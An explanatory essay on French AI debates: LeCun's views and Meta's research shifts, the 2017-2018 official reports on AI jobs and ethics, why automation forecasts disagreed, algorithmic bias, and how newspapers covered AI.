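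In June 2026 Meta had a new head of AI research, Dawn Song. Hale (2026) reports in *New Meta AI research chief says the next frontier is AI agents* that Song wants to build "economically valuable" agents, a more commercial aim than the one LeCun set in 2013. In November, La Lettre reported in *Meta France lance un plan de départs* (2026) that Meta's French subsidiary was arranging for about 100 of its 300 employees to leave. Thobel (2026), in *Meta France*, describes the departures as voluntary. The subsidiary has long employed sales and marketing staff as well as researchers, so it is unclear from the total how many researchers will remain.

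### LeCun on intelligence and risk

LeCun's long-term goal at Facebook was to build a machine he would call "unambiguously intelligent", but in 2015 he thought this was a long way off. "Right now, even the best AI systems are dumb," he told Popular Science, because they lacked common sense. People who hear that someone picked up a bottle and left the room know that the bottle is gone and that the person probably walked through a door. Machines at the time could not work this out. LeCun thought they would have to learn as people do, by observing the world without labels or rewards, and admitted that researchers did not have "even a basic principle" for building such a system.

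LeCun also dismissed the film plot in which an isolated inventor in Alaska builds a complete AI far ahead of everyone else. He argued that the problem was too hard even for a single large company. This is a decent argument against one danger, a sudden breakthrough that surprises the rest of the world, but it doesn't show that a powerful system would be safe if thousands of people built it together.

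LeCun was right that learning without labels would matter. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text, and they now easily answer questions like the one about the bottle. But this also means machines could get much more common sense from text alone than his example suggested.

LeCun still considers text the wrong source for learning about the world. His new company, AMI, has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), to build "world models", which learn how the physical world behaves. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

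LeCun's preferred method, called JEPA, uses vectors much as "Embed the World" did. A program that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to guess details such as how every leaf will move. A JEPA network predicts only a vector that summarises the next scene, so it can ignore unpredictable details. Tech Times describes papers from LeCun's circle, published in May 2026, that support the theory but find that current models are still brittle.

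In November 2026, after a mathematician working with Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, Wang said that superintelligence was arriving and that people should not hand control of society to it. LeCun replied that an AI that still cannot drive is a funny kind of superintelligence (Imperatrice, 2026, *« La superintelligence est en train d'arriver »*). Specialised AI can drive. Waymo's cars had covered nearly 100 million miles without a driver by June 2025, with 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to an analysis of the company's data quoted by parlonsfutur. LeCun's objection makes more sense if he meant general-purpose systems like Claude, but a system can be dangerous without being able to drive.

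## The French debate on AI ethics and jobs

In the late 2010s, French officials and politicians mostly argued about whether AI would put people out of work and who should be responsible for the decisions that companies and public bodies were handing over to software. Superintelligence was a side issue. Three official inquiries dealt with jobs and responsibility between January 2017 and March 2018. They mainly proposed training, research and advice, with few binding rules.

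### What the official reports proposed

The Conseil d'orientation pour l'emploi, which advises the French government on employment policy, published the first volume of *Automatisation, numérisation et emploi* in January 2017. The council estimated that automation threatened the existence of fewer than 10% of French jobs. *Nouvelle vague technologique et emploi*, an article on its findings, adds that most occupations would change rather than disappear, and that skilled work would become more common. In September the council published a second volume, which covered the skills workers would need and outlined a national strategy for developing them.

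The data protection authority, CNIL, took on ethics because a 2016 law required it to study the social questions that digital technology raises. It chose algorithms as its subject for 2017. They had just been in the news, partly because of a dispute over Admission Post-Bac, the software that assigned school leavers to university places. CNIL invited any organisation to hold its own debate, rather than use a small expert committee. Sixty partners ran 45 events for about 3,000 people, according to the resulting report, *Comment permettre à l'homme de garder la main ?* (Demiaux and Si Abdallah, 2017). Experts did most of the talking at these events, so CNIL also brought 37 ordinary citizens together for a day in Montpellier.

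The report rests on two principles. Under "fairness", an algorithm should serve the interests of its users, including their interests as citizens and as members of a community. Under "vigilance", everyone involved, from the designer to the final user, should keep questioning how the system behaves, because a system that learns from data can behave in ways nobody foresaw. CNIL's *How can humans keep the upper hand?* (2017), an English summary, lists six recommendations:

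- teach designers, professionals and citizens how algorithms affect them
- make algorithms easier to understand, partly by strengthening existing rights
- design systems that avoid the "black box" effect
- create a national platform for auditing algorithms
- fund research on ethical AI
- strengthen ethics inside companies, for example with ethics committees

The audit platform was the most ambitious of these because it would have let outsiders test a system instead of relying on its owner's claims.

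Cédric Villani, a mathematician and member of parliament, led the third inquiry at the prime minister's request. Its report, *For a Meaningful Artificial Intelligence* (Villani, Schoenauer and colleagues, March 2018), proposed opening up more data, concentrating on health, transport, the environment and defence, and creating a national ethics committee for digital technology. The official summary, Mission Villani's *Le rapport Villani en 10 pages* (2018), also describes temporarily easing some regulations so that companies could test products in real conditions. *For a Meaningful AI*, AI for Humanity's online edition of the report, discusses the need to explain AI to the public and calls the role of the media "vital".

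The government adopted the industrial and scientific proposals fastest. President Macron announced a national strategy that same month and promised €1.5 billion in public money by 2022. According to the Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS Report*, the plan also included luring French researchers back from Silicon Valley and developing rules to make AI transparent, explainable and non-discriminatory. A pilot committee on digital ethics started work in 2019. Binding rules for AI systems came mainly from the European Union, which adopted a regulation three years after the European Commission proposed it in April 2021.

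Ethics and industrial policy had been linked from the start. A 2017 government plan included both CNIL's debate and a target of investing more than €25 million in each of 10 French start-ups within five years, according to a timeline by the Observatoire de l'IA de Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne (2022).

### Why the job forecasts disagreed

Fear of machines taking jobs is much older than AI. Le Ru (2016), writing for the government's policy institute France Stratégie, recalls the textile workers who saw mechanical looms as a threat in the early nineteenth century. In the 2010s, researchers began publishing precise percentages for the share of jobs at risk, and their estimates differed widely. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation. Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated 9% for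 the United States. Institut Sapiens (2019), a French think tank, reports that their figure for France was also 9%.

Both teams defined "high risk" as a probability of automation above 70%. The main difference was that Frey and Osborne gave each occupation a single probability, while Arntz and colleagues let it vary between workers with the same job title. Frey and Osborne worked with machine learning specialists to label 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model on the labels, using features such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity the work required, and applied it to 702 occupations. Arntz and colleagues used a survey in which individual workers reported what they did.

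Frey and Osborne, for example, gave bookkeeping clerks a 98% probability of automation, so all of them count as high-risk. But in the survey, only 24% of these clerks did their job without any group work or face-to-face contact, which are hard to automate. If, to use invented probabilities, those clerks had a risk of 80% and the rest had a risk of 50%, the share counted as high-risk would fall from 100% to 24%. The average risk would fall much less, from 98% to 57% (0.24 × 80% + 0.76 × 50%).

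Much of the gap between the two headline figures can therefore come from the cut-off. Rating tasks moves many workers from just above the 70% cut-off to the middle of the range, where they are no longer counted although machines could still do a lot of their work. If the cut-off in the example were 45%, the count would include all 100 clerks again.

The French council also looked at what employees did at work, which helps explain why its figure was so close to 9%. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because studies with similar methods are likely to share the same mistakes.

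Rating tasks is still the better method, since a job title covers very different kinds of work. But it can understate the risk to jobs. If software takes over 60% of the work of each of 100 clerks, it hasn't fully automated anyone's job, yet the employer could give the remaining work to 40 of them and dismiss the rest. Whether that happens depends on demand, since cheaper bookkeeping might bring in enough new clients to keep all 100 busy.

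These percentages were estimates of what machines could technically do, not forecasts of unemployment. They came with a vague date or none at all, and they left out what automation would cost and how many new jobs it might create.

### What has happened to jobs since

Generative AI is now common in French companies. Genre and Parpais report that two-thirds of firms with 20 or more employees said they used it, mainly in support functions, in a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026.

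The best French evidence on jobs so far is *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, which the Banque de France published in October 2026. Since the end of 2022, permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in the occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, a trade press report on the study, puts the fall at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Yet total employment does not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

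These findings are compatible because fewer people are also leaving their jobs. A firm with 100 employees might once have lost 15 people a year and hired 15. If it now loses 10 and hires 10, it still has 100 employees and no one has visibly been replaced by a machine, but there are five fewer openings a year for people looking for their first permanent job.

AI may not be the whole cause. Comparing more and less exposed occupations removes the effect of a general slowdown, but not that of a shock that happened to hit exposed occupations harder, such as the end of the technology hiring boom after the pandemic. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), says that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment. It also cites a survey in which 62% of French respondents thought AI put jobs at risk.

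The council's 2017 view that few jobs would disappear and most would change has so far fit the data better than the idea that half of all jobs would soon vanish. This doesn't confirm its 10% figure, which had no deadline. Firms in the Banque de France survey expect a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years, and the technology is still improving quickly.

The forecasts were less accurate about which jobs would be affected. INSEE (2026), the national statistics office, finds that employment in the most exposed sectors has started to fall over the past two years, most notably in computer programming, although the value that sector produces is rising. Frey and Osborne had given application software developers a risk of only about 4%, because they considered originality hard to automate. The French council had expected skilled work in general to gain. Language models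 then turned out to be very good at writing code, which is skilled work done in text.

### Bias, accountability and who pays for ethics

CNIL worried more about unintended bias than about deliberate discrimination. In *Robots vs algorithmes*, Crépel and Cardon (2022) quote a *Washington Post* headline from October 2019 about a medical algorithm that favoured white patients over sicker black patients. The software was meant to identify the American patients who most needed extra care, using the expected cost of treatment as a proxy for need. Less had been spent on black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the software ranked the black patients as less in need.

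A program like this can be accurate and still unfair. It learns to match its examples, and here the examples recorded spending instead of illness. More data of the same kind would only have made the program better at predicting spending. CNIL was right to treat the choice of data as an ethical question in itself.

When one company designs an AI system, another trains it and a public office uses it, each can avoid accountability by blaming the others if it goes wrong. Demiaux and Si Abdallah also warn that people trust machines too much and may be glad to avoid the strain of making decisions. French law already required human involvement in some automated decisions, but that protects nobody if the official approves everything the computer suggests. CNIL wanted to rethink the requirement.

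They also describe the logic of learning algorithms as opaque even to the people who build them. Anyone with the weights can, however, calculate exactly how a network reached its output. It is hard to turn those millions of multiplications into a reason that a rejected applicant could understand and challenge.

Companies responded by funding ethics research themselves. In January 2019 Facebook announced that it would help create an Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich, with $7.5 million over five years. Facebook and the university described the institute as independent. There is a reasonable case for such an arrangement, because research on AI ethics needs money and university researchers are freer to criticise a company than its own staff are. CNIL had also asked companies to do more about ethics.

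The objection is that Facebook was paying for research on a field in which it had a large commercial interest, while it was under heavy criticism for its handling of personal data. Even without censorship, researchers who hope for a second grant may avoid the questions that would most embarrass Facebook, and the company gains some respectability whatever they publish. This doesn't show that the Munich researchers distorted their work. But Facebook had no obligation to change a product in response to their findings, so the centre could not replace an outside audit of the kind CNIL proposed.

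Crépel and Cardon mention a similar suspicion that the ethical charters technology companies publish are "ethics washing". By 2020, one inventory listed at least 160 sets of AI ethics guidelines from companies, researchers and public bodies. Most agreed on privacy, transparency and fairness. Principles that general are easy to agree on, and AI had no equivalent of the professional culture and disciplinary bodies that make medical ethics work in practice.

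### How newspapers covered AI

Most people encountered these arguments in newspapers, and researchers have measured the coverage in several ways. None of the studies singles out Tual's articles.

*Analyse des récits médiatiques de l'IA* (Crépel, 2023), a set of slides from the research university Sciences Po, covers the largest French collection, with 45,608 articles from 281 French sources published between January 2011 and January 2021. Four people labelled 2,000 articles as neutral, critical or promising based on the headline and opening paragraph, and a program trained on these labels sorted the rest. It classed 32,447 articles as neutral, 8,900 as promising and 4,261 as critical, or about two promising articles for every critical one.

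The program made many mistakes with the rarest category, which is almost certainly criticism. In a manual check of 200 articles, only 47% of the articles it had put in that category belonged there, and it found only 56% of the articles that did. The checkers counted 16 articles in that category and 48 in what must be the promising one. The real imbalance may therefore have been closer to three to one, though 16 articles are too few to be sure.

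Bertin (2023), in *La lexie intelligence artificielle dans les titres de presse français*, used a much smaller sample and read the texts himself. He collected 82 headlines and standfirsts (the short summaries under a headline) mentioning AI in six national dailies between 20 January 2021 and 20 January 2022. He too found more enthusiasm than worry, but the papers differed a great deal. The conservative *Le Figaro* supplied 38 of the 82, with 17 about business and only 5 about ethics. The three in the left-wing *L'Humanité* were about ethics, surveillance and the race for power. *Libération*, also on the left, had only four and seemed mostly amused by AI in the arts.

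*Le Monde* supplied 24 articles. About a quarter dealt with business and six with ethics, mainly regulation. One of the six reported a warning from the pilot ethics committee about manipulative chatbots, a year before ChatGPT was released. Bertin notes that the paper tended to leave praise and criticism to outside contributors, such as a lawyer who welcomed the European regulation and a magistrate who thought it did not take citizens into account.

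He also found no sign in *Le Monde*'s headlines of an effort to explain how AI works. This is weak evidence about the articles, since an article can explain a neural network well under a headline about a product. His sample also covers only one year, just before ChatGPT, and leaves out stories whose headlines named a program or a company without using the words "artificial intelligence".

Crépel and Cardon studied criticism in more detail, but in American and British newspapers, so their results may not hold for France. They gathered 29,342 articles from 2015 to 2019 and used a program trained on 2,000 hand-labelled headlines to pick out 2,091 critical articles. "Robots put jobs at risk" counted as critical, for example, and "AI to create more than 7m jobs" did not. They then mapped which terms appeared in the same sentences.

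The critical articles fell into two groups of nearly equal size. Those in the first described a threat to humanity as a whole from robots or autonomous machines, at a vague date often decades or centuries away. Those in the second covered algorithms already in use, such as Facebook's news feed, facial recognition and software that predicts crime. They complained of discrimination, surveillance and censorship, and the victims were particular people, including women, children and black patients. Crépel and Cardon call the first group prophecy and the second criticism.

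CNIL's report belongs mostly with the second group. In the preface, its chair, Isabelle Falque-Pierrotin, complained about apocalyptic stories of hostile robots and mass unemployment, and wanted attention on existing problems. That was sensible advice for regulators in 2017, who could inspect a university admissions program but not a machine that didn't exist yet. It is too strict as a general rule, because a danger can be real even if it is far off.

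Articles about jobs made up 14% of the critical articles and fall on the robot side of the map. They were most common in 2017 and 2018 and became much rarer in 2019, three years before hiring of young people in France began to fall in the occupations most exposed to AI.
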